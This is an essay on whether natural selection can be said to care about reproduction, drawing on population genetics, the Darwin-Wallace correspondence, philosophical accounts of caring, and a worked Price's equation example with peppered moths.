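# Does natural selection care about reproduction? Selecting for an outcome and valuing it

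## Natural selection and the claim that it has no aims

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because heritable differences between its members make some leave more descendants than others. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea together in 1858, and Darwin set it out at length a year later in *On the Origin of Species*. Over many generations, natural selection produces organisms whose parts and habits look designed for having offspring. Many people, including biologists, therefore say that it "wants" genes to spread, or that it "cares about" nothing but reproduction. Most would also say that it has no mind. What "wants" and "cares about" can mean in that case is a question for philosophy as much as for biology, and it is nearly as old as the theory.

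In 1978 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three principles, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Selection*: the individuals of a species differ, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Darwin's example of wolves shows how these combine. Limited food and nesting sites, predators and disease keep every population from growing without limit, so only some wolves live to breed. Those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. Their cubs tend to have long legs too, so a trait that began in one or a few animals spreads to most of the pack's descendants. Long legs are then an adaptation, meaning a trait that exists because one of its effects, here speed, led its bearers to leave more young. The wolves' hunts, deaths and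 litters fully explain this change, without any plan for wolves.

### What fitness counts

Biologists measure reproductive success as fitness, the expected number of offspring or copies that an organism, a genotype or an allele leaves. An allele is one version of a gene, and a genotype is the combination of alleles that an organism carries. Fitness depends on the expected number rather than the actual one, so if a rockfall kills a fast, long-legged wolf before it breeds, the wolf leaves no offspring, but its death doesn't mean that long legs lower fitness. Biologists call changes caused by such accidents drift and distinguish them from selection.

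In mathematical models fitness is a number attached to a genotype. Suppose a gene has two alleles, A and a, with frequencies $p$ and $q$, and each animal carries two copies. Write $w_{AA}$ for the fitness of animals with two A alleles, $w_{Aa}$ for those with one of each, and $w_{aa}$ for those with two a alleles. Weighting each fitness by how common its genotype is gives the average fitness of the population, $\bar{w} = p^2 w_{AA} + 2pq\,w_{Aa} + q^2 w_{aa}$. The frequency of A in the next generation is then

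$$p' = p \cdot \frac{p\,w_{AA} + q\,w_{Aa}}{\bar{w}}$$

The top of the fraction is the average fitness of the A alleles, so A becomes more common whenever its copies do better than the population as a whole. If A starts at 10 per cent and the three fitnesses are 1.2, 1.1 and 1, it rises to about 10.9 per cent after one generation and passes 90 per cent after around fifty. If animals with one copy of each allele do best instead, both alleles persist, and the less fit combinations reappear in every generation.

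Different measures of fitness can give different results. If two variants leave the same average number of offspring but one breeds at half the age of the other, the early breeder will spread. Some alleles spread without helping their carriers reproduce. An allele can also spread through animals other than its bearer, so biologists also use a broader measure called inclusive fitness. It adds an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness, to its effects on its own reproduction.

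If a rare allele makes its bearer give up one expected offspring so that a full brother gains three, the allele spreads. The brother has a 0.5 chance of carrying a copy of the allele inherited from the same parent, so on average copies in the brother gain 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 offspring, more than the one the bearer lost. For a half-brother, the chance is 0.25 and the average gain is only 0.75, so the allele declines. The general condition, that relatedness times the recipient's gain must exceed the bearer's loss, is called Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who published it in 1964.

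"Selection cares about reproduction" is ambiguous, whatever "cares" means, because "reproduction" could refer to organisms or to alleles. When an animal gives up an offspring for its brother, the animal reproduces less even though the allele behind the sacrifice reproduces more.

### Darwin's metaphor and Wallace's objection

Darwin himself described natural selection as if it were an agent. In the first edition of the *Origin* (1859), he wrote that it "may be said" that natural selection is "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation throughout the world, rejecting the bad and preserving the good. In the 1860 edition he changed the wording to "may metaphorically be said", and he kept the change in later editions, as the comparison of editions on the website Darwin Online shows. In the same revision, he also capitalised "nature" a few lines earlier.

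In the third edition (1861), Darwin answered critics of the term "natural selection". Some held that "selection" implied conscious choice by the animals that changed, and that the theory could not apply to plants because they have no will. Others complained that he spoke of selection as an active power or a deity. In a passage added to that edition, also available on Darwin Online, he granted that the term was literally a misnomer, which he changed to "false term" in 1869. But he pointed out that chemists spoke of the "elective affinities" of the elements without anyone supposing that an acid chooses its base, and that no one objected when authors wrote of gravity ruling the planets. He thought everyone understood such expressions and that brevity almost required them. He used "Nature" to mean "only the aggregate action and product of many natural laws".

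The explanation did not satisfy Wallace, who had discovered natural selection alongside Darwin. In a letter of 2 July 1866, he told Darwin that intelligent people kept failing to see that selection works by itself, and he gave two recent examples. An article in the *Quarterly Journal of Science* had called Darwin blind for not seeing that selection needs an intelligent "chooser" to keep watch, and the French philosopher Paul Janet reportedly held that it needs thought and direction. Wallace blamed the term "natural selection", the constant comparison with human breeders, and the habit of personifying Nature, which he admitted he shared. He urged Darwin to adopt the philosopher Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest", which he considered a plain statement of the facts. He added that Nature does not so much select special variations as exterminate the most unfavourable ones.

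Wallace overstated part of his case. The letter's editors point out that two of the phrases he attributed to Darwin, Nature "preferring" and Nature "seeking only the good of the species", do not occur in the *Origin*. Another phrase he quoted does occur there. Darwin wrote that man selects only for his own good, and Nature "only for that of the being which she tends". Tending a creature for its own good is very close to caring for it, and Darwin kept the sentence in every later edition.

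In his reply of 5 July 1866, Darwin agreed with nearly everything but changed little. He called Spencer's expression, "the survival of the fittest", excellent, but objected that it could not be used as a noun governing a verb. "Natural selection lengthened the wolf's leg" is normal English, for example, but putting Spencer's phrase in its place makes the sentence awkward. Darwin noted that Spencer still used "natural selection" himself. He thought the term was too widespread to give up, and said that whether it lasted would depend on the survival of the fittest. He also doubted that any wording would have made the subject clear to some people. The fifth edition, of 1869, added Spencer's phrase to the heading of the fourth chapter and to a dozen or so places in the text. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest*, Wallace crossed out "natural selection" throughout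 his own copy of the first edition and pencilled Spencer's phrase in the margin.

The rival phrase, "survival of the fittest," was misunderstood too. In 1871 James Martineau took it to mean survival of the better, and Spencer had to defend it. The phrase also names the wrong quantity, since survival matters to selection only so far as it leads to descendants. The allele in the sum above, for example, spreads even though it harms its bearer.

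Darwin's comparison with gravity is sound but limited. A metaphor is harmless when nobody draws conclusions from the part that is not literal, and astronomers do not infer that gravity has intentions because it is said to "rule". "Selection" is easier to misread because wings and eyes, unlike orbits, look as if someone made them for a purpose. In the 1860s many educated readers believed that someone had. To them "Nature selects" sounded like a statement that conceded their view, and Wallace's two critics read it that way.

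### A word for ends without a mind

A century later biologists were still nervous about such language, now chiefly when they described organisms. Some would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay them, because that seemed to imply that a future event caused a present one. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested that his colleagues drop "teleology", the old name for explanation by ends or purposes, and call end-directed systems "teleonomic". In *Teleonomy*, the philosopher Boris Hennig (2011) traces the adjective back to the psychologist Floyd Allport, who applied it to people's behaviour in 1937. Hennig finds the same idea in both Allport and Pittendrigh, that one can describe a thing by the end it is directed at without claiming that the end, or anybody's idea of the end, brought it about. We can say that the turtle's trip up the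 beach is directed at egg-laying, and then explain separately, by natural selection, why it is.

Later authors used "teleonomy" in other senses, and Hennig thinks Pittendrigh was wrong to blame Aristotle for the doctrine he wanted to avoid. Neither problem undermines the distinction between describing and explaining. The distinction also applies to selection, although Pittendrigh's followers did not intend that use. Someone who says that selection cares about reproduction may be offering an explanation, in which a concern for reproduction makes things happen, or may only be describing which way things tend.

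Biologists and philosophers usually hold that organisms have goals but the process that produced them does not. The philosopher Samir Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, writes that accepting Darwinism means giving up the idea that evolution is "in any sense" goal-directed, though its products, well-adapted organisms, do behave in goal-directed ways. The biologist Ernst Mayr drew the same distinction because he held that a goal-directed process has an endpoint and follows a program that encodes the endpoint beforehand. A salmon swimming to its native stream has such a program, in its genes and in what it has learned, but a population of salmon changing over ten thousand years does not.

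"In any sense" is a strong claim, though, and Mayr's test is not the only one. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose views Okasha discusses alongside Mayr's, looked for systems that reach an end by different routes and correct for disturbances on the way, and he did not require a program. It is less clear whether selection fails that test too.

### The alien god

*An Alien God*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known modern statement of the view that selection achieves a great deal while intending nothing. Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argues that organisms are not accidents. Mutation is random, but what a gene does correlates with how often its bearers reproduce, and the effects of that correlation build up over millions of years. Selection is in this sense an optimisation process, because it reliably produces outcomes that rank high on some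 ordering and would be rare by chance. He even holds that theologians who inferred a maker were nearer the truth than people who thought mice arose spontaneously from straw. But he says the maker has no mind, and he likens it to Azathoth, the blind idiot god of H. P. Lovecraft's stories.

He first criticizes a loose use of the word "helpful". The biologist George Williams had remarked that many non-biologists think rattlesnakes grow rattles for the benefit of people, who get a warning. A rattle may well help a hiker, but that benefit alone cannot explain why rattles evolved. Genes for slightly better rattles had to become more frequent among rattlesnakes because of what the rattles did. Perhaps large animals that heard a rattle stepped elsewhere, or perhaps the noise drew an attacker to the tail and away from the head. Williams observed that a dog that seizes a viper by the tail is likely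 to lose the fight. Either effect would lead to more young rattlesnakes.

The same reasoning counts against treating evolution as a single agent. Foxes look well made for catching rabbits, and rabbits for escaping foxes. A single designer of both would be wasting effort, like an engineer who built a toaster with one part to bring current to the coils and another to keep it away. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no single Evolution directing the whole, only as many "evolutions" as there are breeding populations. So if selection cares about reproduction, it cannot care about reproduction in general. At most, something in the fox population is associated with more copies of fox genes, and something in the rabbit population works against it.

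The human retina illustrates natural selection's lack of foresight, which is the ability to act now because of a represented future result, rather than because of past results. The retina's light-sensitive cells lie at the back, and the nerves run out in front of them and have to pass through the retina to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. Other lineages have evolved retinas the right way round. A human engineer would redraw the plan, changing several parts at once or accepting a useless prototype for the sake of a later model. No single mutation can reroute the whole retina, and an animal with its cells turned round but its nerves unchanged is blind and leaves no descendants in which the rest of the improvement could occur. Selection can build an eye out of a light-sensitive patch, as Darwin argued, but only if each step is advantageous when it happens. The better eye therefore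 stays out of reach even if its owners would have left more young.

When an elephant's last set of teeth falls out, it starves. By then it will have no more calves, so a quick death, or pleasant dreams during a slow one, would not reduce the spread of its genes. Yudkowsky imagines asking for this mercy from a human with power over the matter, who would probably agree because it would sacrifice nothing. He begins to make the same plea to natural selection, but breaks off because "There's no one to argue with." Genes that replicate more often become more frequent, and natural selection does not spread a change that makes no difference to replication, however much suffering it would spare.

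Yudkowsky's argument depends on an unstated premise, that the old elephant has also stopped helping its relatives. Inclusive fitness counts such help, so a grandmother who still provides it is not irrelevant to reproduction. With that premise, the case clearly shows that selection is not kind. It does not show that selection is indifferent to reproduction, because a being that cared only about calves would also let the elephant starve. Such a being, however, could hear the elephant's plea, see that granting it would not reduce the number of calves, and refuse. Selection in the elephant population involves only births, deaths and changing gene frequencies, with nobody to consider the plea or refuse it.

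That leaves two ways to read the sentence "natural selection cares about reproduction". If caring requires someone who can have the outcome in mind, or to whom it matters, the sentence is false, even though biologists find it useful. But people also use the word more loosely, for a steady tendency towards one result at the expense of others. Is the sentence simply false, or is it true in this looser sense?

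## What caring consists of, shown in a parent and a thermostat

A two-year-old boy wakes at night with a temperature of 39.5 °C, breathing fast. His mother hears him and takes him to a doctor, who diagnoses pneumonia and prescribes an antibiotic. She pictures him running about again in a week, and sets an alarm so she doesn't miss a dose. Two days later he is no better, so she takes him back and the doctor tries a different drug. She will be relieved if he recovers and will grieve for years if he dies. She clearly cares whether he gets well.

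The thermostat in her hallway keeps the house at about 20 °C. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as it cools. At 19.5 °C the strip closes an electrical contact, which starts the boiler, and at 20.5 °C it opens the contact again. When someone leaves a window open, the boiler runs for longer. But the thermostat doesn't care whether the house is warm. If the boiler breaks down, the contact just stays closed while the house gets colder, because the thermostat has no other way of heating it. If someone holds a candle under the strip, the boiler shuts off even when the house is freezing.

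People say that a thermostat "wants" the house at 20 °C, but few think it cares. A parent and a thermostat differ in several ways, and philosophers disagree about which ones matter. Some think a goal is just a pattern in behaviour, which would make the difference between the two a matter of degree. Others think only something with a will or feelings can care.

### Purpose as the correction of errors

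The least demanding account came out of a wartime engineering problem. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The three tried to define purpose by what an object does to its surroundings and what they do to it. They proposed that behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo passes this test, but a clock fails it, even though somebody made the clock for a purpose, because its movement is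 not heading for any final condition.

Rosenblueth and his co-authors admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and used negative feedback to make it more precise. In negative feedback, the distance between the present state and the goal controls what the system does next. A thermostat with target temperature $G$ and actual temperature $T$ has an error of $e = G - T$. When $e$ rises above half a degree, the boiler starts and $e$ shrinks. When $e$ falls below minus half a degree, the boiler stops and the house cools back towards the target. If an electrician wired the contact backwards, so that the boiler ran when the house was hot, each error would produce a larger one. They also described how feedback can go wrong by overshooting. They compared a badly damped machine with a patient with a diseased cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it carries a glass of water to the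 mouth, until the water spills.

This definition does not require the future causes that worried Pittendrigh's colleagues. The torpedo turns because it is currently off course, and the eventual explosion does not cause the turn.

The essay's definition combines a tendency towards a result with correction along the way, but one of its examples shows that a system can have the tendency alone. A snake may strike at a frog so fast that no signal from the frog can adjust the strike once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed such behaviour as purposeful, yet they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. It is simpler to say that the strike tends towards a result and nothing corrects it on the way.

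Goals that do not exist are harder to explain by feedback. A cat may wait for an hour at a hole with no mouse in it. Feedback needs signals from the goal, and an absent mouse sends none, so the waiting must depend on something in the cat that stands for a mouse. Likewise, the mother acts on the thought of her son's recovery, which has not happened and may never happen. Rosenblueth and colleagues did allow for prediction. They noted that an amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. But they treated prediction as a more elaborate form of feedback, and their definition does not depend on what in the cat represents the mouse.

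They also wrote that someone who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose, not particular muscle movements. This points to something more than feedback, since a person whose right arm is in plaster will use her left, whereas the thermostat has only one movement.

### Goals inferred from choices and predictions

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from what they buy, without looking inside them. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first, provided that she never buys the second when she could have afforded the first. The mother reveals a preference in this sense when she chooses a night in a waiting room over a night in bed. The thermostat also reveals a preference, if running the boiler and not running it count as its options.

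But we can infer someone's goal from a choice only if we know what that person believes. Suppose another mother gives her sick child herbal tea instead of the antibiotic because a neighbour has persuaded her that antibiotics are poison. She makes the opposite choice from the first mother, but she also wants her child to get well. A mother who knew the tea was useless and wanted her child to stay ill might choose it too, so an observer who saw only the choice of tea could not tell which goal was behind it.

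The philosopher Daniel Dennett attributed beliefs and goals together, using a method of prediction he called the intentional stance, which he described in *True Believers* (1981). The predictor assumes that a thing is rational, then works out what it ought to believe, given its surroundings and its past, and what it ought to want. The predictor then expects it to do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably, over a wide range of circumstances, really has beliefs and goals, and that there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them.

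The method works well on the mother. A stranger who learns that she wants her son to recover and believes the drug is failing can predict that she will go back to the doctor, and that she will take a taxi if her car won't start. Nobody could work that out from the state of her muscles and nerves. Dennett contrasted such cases with a lectern. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is, and believes that standing still will keep it there, predicts its behavior correctly every time, but anyone who knows that lecterns are heavy and have no motor can already make the same prediction.

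The thermostat falls between these cases. We can predict its behavior correctly by saying what it wants, but we can predict it just as well by saying that it closes the contact at 19.5 °C. Dennett also pointed out that its supposed beliefs are hardly about anything definite, since the same switch, wired to a different sensor, could control the level of water in a tank. If engineers gave it more sensors and more ways of heating a house, attributing beliefs to it would become more definite and more useful. He thought no single improvement would turn a mere device into a thing with real beliefs.

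Critics object that this makes goals depend on whoever is doing the predicting. A being that could calculate the path of every particle would not need to mention goals, so perhaps they are only a convenience for the rest of us. Dennett answered that such a being would miss a real pattern. It could calculate the mother's drive to the surgery and, separately, the taxi ride she would have taken instead, without noticing that both end in the same place for the same reason. This is a good argument that goals are real, but it leaves open whether a thing with goals must care about them, since the intentional stance would work equally well on a mother who felt nothing.

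Biologists who call an organism an agent can also mean several things. In *The Concept of Agent in Biology* (2023), Okasha distinguishes four meanings of the word. In the minimal sense, an agent is anything that does something. Researchers in artificial intelligence mean a system that senses its surroundings and adjusts its behaviour to pursue a goal. Economists mean a chooser with consistent preferences. Philosophers usually mean a being that acts on beliefs and desires, which some restrict to humans and others extend to many vertebrates. Okasha also separates the claim that organisms really are agents from the claim that it is useful to treat them as agents, for instance when working out how evolution shaped their behaviour. Evidence that it is useful to treat organisms as agents does not show that they are agents.

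Okasha suspects that none of the four concepts captures what is distinctive about organisms, because none includes autonomy. An organism must keep itself going to exist, whereas a thermostat can fail at its task for years and still be a thermostat. So a thing can satisfy all the accounts considered so far without having anything at stake.

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), Thomas Doctor, Michael Levin and colleagues define care in a way that covers this whole range of systems. They describe it as a concern to relieve stress, which is roughly the gap between a system's present condition and its optimal one. The definition is deliberately broad because they expect bioengineers and computer scientists to produce beings that look like no evolved animal, and they want to compare these beings with cells and people regardless of what each is made of or where it came from. They measure care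 by the extent, in space and time, of the goals a system can pursue. A bacterium's goals concern its immediate surroundings, while a person may work for something that will happen after her death. This gives them a common scale, but if any gap between actual and optimal counts as stress, a thermostat in a cold hallway has a little of what a mother has when her child is breathing fast, and "care" no longer marks the difference between them that most people use the word to mark.

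### Caring as a matter of will or of feeling

Harry Frankfurt (1988), in *The Importance of What We Care About*, begins with the fact that things matter to us. In his view, a person who cares about something identifies with it, so she loses when it is harmed and benefits when it does well. A desire can last only a moment, but someone who cares about a thing must think of herself as having a future in which she will go on looking after it. Frankfurt held that caring requires self-consciousness because the person guides herself in this way.

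In other papers Frankfurt explained this commitment through desires about desires. His standard example is an addict who does not want to be one. She craves a cigarette, but she wants her desire to quit to be the one that moves her. On this account, she cares about quitting because she endorses that desire wholeheartedly. Frankfurt concluded that being wholehearted consists only in having no inclination to change how she is. If it were a further attitude or feeling, she might be at odds with that too, and would then need another to endorse it, and so on without end.

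The philosopher Bennett Helm, in *Freedom of the Heart*, replies that a person can will something without caring about it. He imagines Martin, an executive who is proud of his career and finds time with his family a chore. Martin realizes that he is missing his children's lives but feels no great loss. He resolves to care more, but the resolution does not make him care. At best he can force himself to go to the soccer games and hope that he comes to care. Someone may likewise fully endorse a desire to help the victims of a distant famine and still not care about them. People can also care without any endorsement. A father whose child has spurned him may wish that he cared less, and a housewife may take great pride in her well-run home though she never consciously decided to run one.

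Helm argues that Martin lacks the pattern of emotions that caring involves. To care about a goal is, among other things, to be afraid when something threatens it, hopeful when it comes within reach, and angry with people who get in the way. It makes no sense to say that someone cares about a thing if nothing that happened to it would make her feel anything. Helm can also avoid Frankfurt's regress, because no single feeling has to be what makes the others count as caring. A feeling counts as part of caring when it fits with the others that the person has, or would have, about the same object. The mother is afraid when the boy breathes fast and will be relieved when his breathing slows. If she felt nothing on hearing that he was safe, we would wonder what her fear had been about.

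Someone may have the right feelings about a thing and still not care about it. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska, in *Holding on to Reasons of the Heart*, describe a person who is glad when the local team wins and disappointed when it loses, though the team isn't important to him. They think that the emotions involved in caring must last, affect a person's whole mood and shape her decisions, so that she sees whatever would help what she cares about as something to be done. On one point they require less than Helm, who thinks that feelings and desires must go together. If a relative is so unpleasant that you have no wish for her company, and this pains you, then in their view you still care about being with her.

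People with little self-consciousness can still care about things, which is a problem for Frankfurt's view that caring requires it. Jaworska (2007), in *Caring and Internality*, gives young children and people with Alzheimer's disease as examples, and develops an account on which caring requires neither reflection on one's motives nor a judgement that the thing is good. Her later paper with Franklin-Hall discusses a mother with Alzheimer's, Doris, a woman in her eighties in the documentary *Complaints of a Dutiful Daughter*. Doris has forgotten who her daughter Debbie is, and is astonished to hear that she is Debbie's mother, yet she shows lasting concern for Debbie's happiness and physical well-being. She could not explain why Debbie matters to her, and she would probably fail any test of wholehearted endorsement, but it would be odd to conclude that she no longer cares.

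Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing is the most demanding. Scheffler (2012) writes in *The Afterlife*, restating his earlier essay *Valuing*, that a person who values something normally believes that it is valuable, is liable to various emotions about it, experiences those emotions as merited, and treats facts about it as reasons for action. He says in a 3:AM interview, *death afterlife justice and value*, that this rules out treating valuing as simply a kind of desiring or believing. The mother meets all the conditions. She believes that her son's life is worth saving, and if he died, she would grieve and think her grief merited.

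Scheffler's belief requirement is open to doubt. In *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, Kubala (2017) describes Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time until he lives in Munich during the 2008 European football championship. He starts watching matches and planning his evenings around them, and when Germany loses, he thinks his disappointment is appropriate. Yet he still says that following football isn't worthwhile. Perhaps he values only the excitement of the crowd. Kubala suggests watching what he does after the tournament, because if he keeps following football once the crowds have gone, he probably values football itself. If that is right, a person can value something without believing it is valuable. Without the belief requirement, Scheffler's account comes close to the emotional accounts of caring.

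Caring and valuing may not be the same thing. Scheffler says the two concepts differ but, for his purposes, sets the difference aside for now. Helm reserves valuing for persons, who can ask themselves what they want to care about, and allows that simpler creatures care without asking this. The paper *Five Theses About Caring* argues instead that to care is to value, and that some animals care.

### Five marks of caring

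These accounts give five features to look for in any system that people describe as caring about an outcome. The first and weakest is a *tendency towards the outcome*, which means the system makes that outcome more likely than it would otherwise be, as a snake's strike makes catching the frog more likely. The second is *correction of deviations*, which negative feedback adds by changing the system's behaviour when things move away from the outcome. The third is *representation of the outcome*, an inner state that stands for the result before it exists and guides what the system does. The cat at the empty hole shows why this is needed. The fourth is *choice of new means when old ones fail*, as in the examples of the taxi and the second antibiotic. The fifth, which Frankfurt, Helm, Jaworska and Scheffler all look for in different ways, is *a stake in the result*, which means things go better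 or worse for the one who cares depending on the outcome.

| Mark | Mother | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency towards the outcome | Yes: treatment makes recovery likelier | Yes: the house stays near 20 °C |
| Correction of deviations | Yes: she acts when he gets worse | Yes: the boiler starts when the house cools |
| Representation of the outcome | Yes: she pictures him well | Barely: a dial setting fixes the target |
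| Choice of new means | Yes: a second drug when the first fails | No: it can only keep the contact closed |
| Stake in the result | Yes: his death would devastate her | No: a frozen house costs it nothing |

The only debatable entry is the one for the thermostat's representation. The dial setting corresponds to 20 °C, and one could call that a representation. But the thermostat never uses the setting to work out how to warm the house, and if a candle is heating the strip, it cannot discover that the house is cold, whereas the mother can suspect that a thermometer is broken. Philosophers disagree about what makes an inner state stand for one thing rather than another, and some settle the question by asking what natural selection favoured the state for.

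The accounts differ in which marks they require. On the feedback account, purpose requires a tendency and correction. On the account that infers preferences from choices, a tendency is enough if it stays consistent across sets of options. Dennett gave no fixed list of marks, but attributing a goal to a system is rarely worth the effort unless the system corrects itself and varies its means. He required neither a particular inner representation nor a stake. The accounts based on will or feeling require a stake. They also presuppose some representation, because nobody can fear for a thing or commit to it without some idea of it.

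These last accounts do not require success, or even action. Suppose the mother is in prison when her son falls ill. She cannot treat him, correct anything or try a second drug, so she does nothing to make his recovery more likely, but she cares as much as if she were at his bedside. Her caring depends on what she is disposed to do and feel. The thermostat achieves its outcome without having a stake in it, and the mother has a stake in a recovery she cannot affect, so a high score on one of the five marks is no evidence of a high score on another.

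### Whether caring needs feeling

The accounts disagree most sharply about the stake and whether it has to be felt. Helm's case for feeling is strongest when the feeling is removed and the conduct stays the same. An agency nurse, for example, might look after the boy. She notices his breathing, knows what recovery would look like, gives each dose on time and asks the doctor for a second drug. If he dies, she will take her next job and feel nothing. She has cared *for* him well, but most people would hesitate to say that she cared *about* him. She matches the mother in correction, representation and choice of means, so something else must distinguish them, and feeling is the obvious candidate.

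But the nurse lacks more than feeling, since she would also stop if the agency stopped paying her. A fairer test is a mother so numbed by depression that she feels nothing as she sits by her son's bed. She still gets up at three every morning to give him his dose, gives up her job to stay with him, and lets nothing distract her from looking after him. Most people would say that she cares about him, perhaps more impressively than a mother whose feelings move her to do the same. This is the best case for Frankfurt's side. He later wrote that love is at heart a matter of the will, not of feeling or belief.

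Helm can reply that his pattern includes the emotions a person would have in other circumstances. The numb mother would have feelings for her son if her illness weren't suppressing them, and they will probably return when it lifts. A counterexample to Helm would need a mother who could never feel anything for her son, whatever happened to him. Intuitions about her are much less firm. Some people would still cite the sleepless nights as evidence that she cares, while others would wonder what she was doing it all for.

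The emotional account also has an internal difficulty. Helm says that emotions are responses to things one already cares about, and that caring consists largely of a pattern of emotions. He thinks the two support each other within a single pattern. But if the mother's fear for the boy makes sense only because she cares about him, the caring seems to come first and the fear to reveal it. *Five Theses About Caring* reaches a similar conclusion, that caring is a distinct psychological state that cannot be reduced to emotion, belief or desire.

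Nobody knows how to detect feelings in creatures very unlike ourselves, so some would drop feeling from the requirements for caring. This difficulty is a good reason to record the other marks of caring separately, but it does not show that caring is possible without feeling. Pain in a fish is also difficult to detect, and that does not show that pain is a kind of behaviour.

Scheffler makes a point that both sides can accept. He asks his audience to imagine that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their deaths, and observes that few people would be indifferent, although none of them would live to experience it. The destruction itself would distress them. In the same way, the mother wants her son to live, not merely to be spared grief. If a doctor offered her a pill to prevent all sorrow at his death instead of the drug that might save him, she would think the offer monstrous.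 Her feelings are about him, and they may give her a stake in his survival without being what she has a stake in.

A thing can also have something to lose without feeling anything. A seedling that grows towards a window will die if it doesn't reach enough light, though it presumably feels nothing as it withers. It has a minimal, biological stake, which the thermostat lacks. This counts as a stake on an account as broad as Doctor and Levin's, but not on accounts that require feeling. The mother has both a biological stake and a felt one, and the thermostat has neither, so the dispute doesn't affect their scores. It does affect seedlings, bacteria and anything else that can die without suffering, and saying that one of these has "a stake" is not very informative without specifying which kind.

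## Moths chosen by a breeder and moths eaten by birds

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Kaj Sotala considers a breeder who keeps a hundred peppered moths and prefers the light ones. He simplifies the real genetics to one colour gene with a light allele and a dark allele. Thirty-six moths have two light alleles and look light, 48 have one of each and look intermediate, and 16 have two dark alleles and look dark. Of the 200 copies of the gene, 120 are light, so the light allele has a frequency of 0.6. The breeder lets all the light moths breed, along with 75 per cent of the intermediate ones and 50 per cent of the dark ones, because moths with the same alleles vary a little and some look light enough.

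That leaves 36 light moths, 36 intermediate and 8 dark. If each contributes 100 gametes (eggs or sperm), the light moths contribute 3,600 light alleles, the intermediate moths 1,800 of each kind, and the dark moths 800 dark ones. Of the next generation's 8,000 alleles, 5,400 are light, a frequency of 0.675.

Suppose the same hundred moths live instead in a wood with pale bark, where birds spot dark moths more easily. Before the moths can breed, the birds eat 12 of the intermediate ones, 8 of the dark ones and none of the light ones. The same 80 moths are left to breed, and the frequency again rises to 0.675. The breeder wanted lighter moths, but the same change happened in the wood without anyone there wanting it.

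### The arithmetic that both populations share

In 1970 George Price, a chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory, published a general equation for change by selection. It gives the change in the average of any measurable quantity from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar{w}}$$

The subscript $i$ stands for one parent, here one of the hundred moths. The quantity of interest, $z_i$, is here the share of that moth's colour alleles that are light, which is 1 for a light moth, 0.5 for an intermediate one and 0 for a dark one. Its breeding success, $w_i$, is 1 if it breeds and 0 if it doesn't. A bar over a letter and $\operatorname{E}$ both mean the average over all hundred moths, so $\bar{z}$ is the frequency of the light allele and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in that frequency. $\Delta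 z_i$ is the share of light alleles in a moth's gametes minus the share in the moth itself. $\operatorname{Cov}(w_i, z_i)$ is the covariance of breeding success with $z$, the average of $w_i z_i$ minus the product of the averages of $w_i$ and $z_i$. It is positive if moths with more light alleles tend to breed more, and negative if they tend to breed less.

The equation takes only a few lines to derive. The gametes of moth $i$ have an average value of $z_i + \Delta z_i$, and they count towards the next generation in proportion to $w_i$. The new average is therefore

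$$\bar{z}' = \frac{\operatorname{E}[w_i(z_i + \Delta z_i)]}{\bar{w}}$$

Subtracting the old average, $\bar{z}$, and writing it as $\bar{w}\bar{z}/\bar{w}$ gives

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{E}(w_i z_i) - \bar{w}\bar{z}}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar{w}}$$

The top of the left-hand fraction is the covariance, so this is Price's equation. For Sotala's moths the figures are:

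| Moths | Number | Share of light alleles, $z$ | Average success, $w$ | Average of $w \times z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 36 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intermediate | 48 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Dark | 16 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.54 |

The covariance is 0.54 − (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.06. The right-hand fraction is zero because light and dark moths can pass on only the allele they have, and intermediate moths pass on each allele half the time. It would not be zero if one allele got into more than half of the intermediate moths' gametes. The allele frequency therefore rises by 0.06 / 0.8 = 0.075, from 0.6 to 0.675.

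The derivation does not depend on why some moths bred and others did not. It uses the definitions of an average and a covariance, and the fact that every gamete comes from a parent. The equation is therefore an identity, true of any population whatever does the selecting, and even if nothing does. Suppose the roof of the breeder's shed leaks one night and drowns 20 moths, and by chance 12 are intermediate and 8 are dark. The covariance is again 0.06 and the frequency again rises by 0.075. This would be drift, since the dark moths were no more likely to drown than the light ones. Price's equation uses the actual number of offspring rather than the expected number, so a covariance calculated from one generation cannot distinguish selection from luck.

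Someone who had only the table could not tell whether a breeder or birds had selected the moths, or whether anyone had wanted the result.

### Birds and peppered moths in the field

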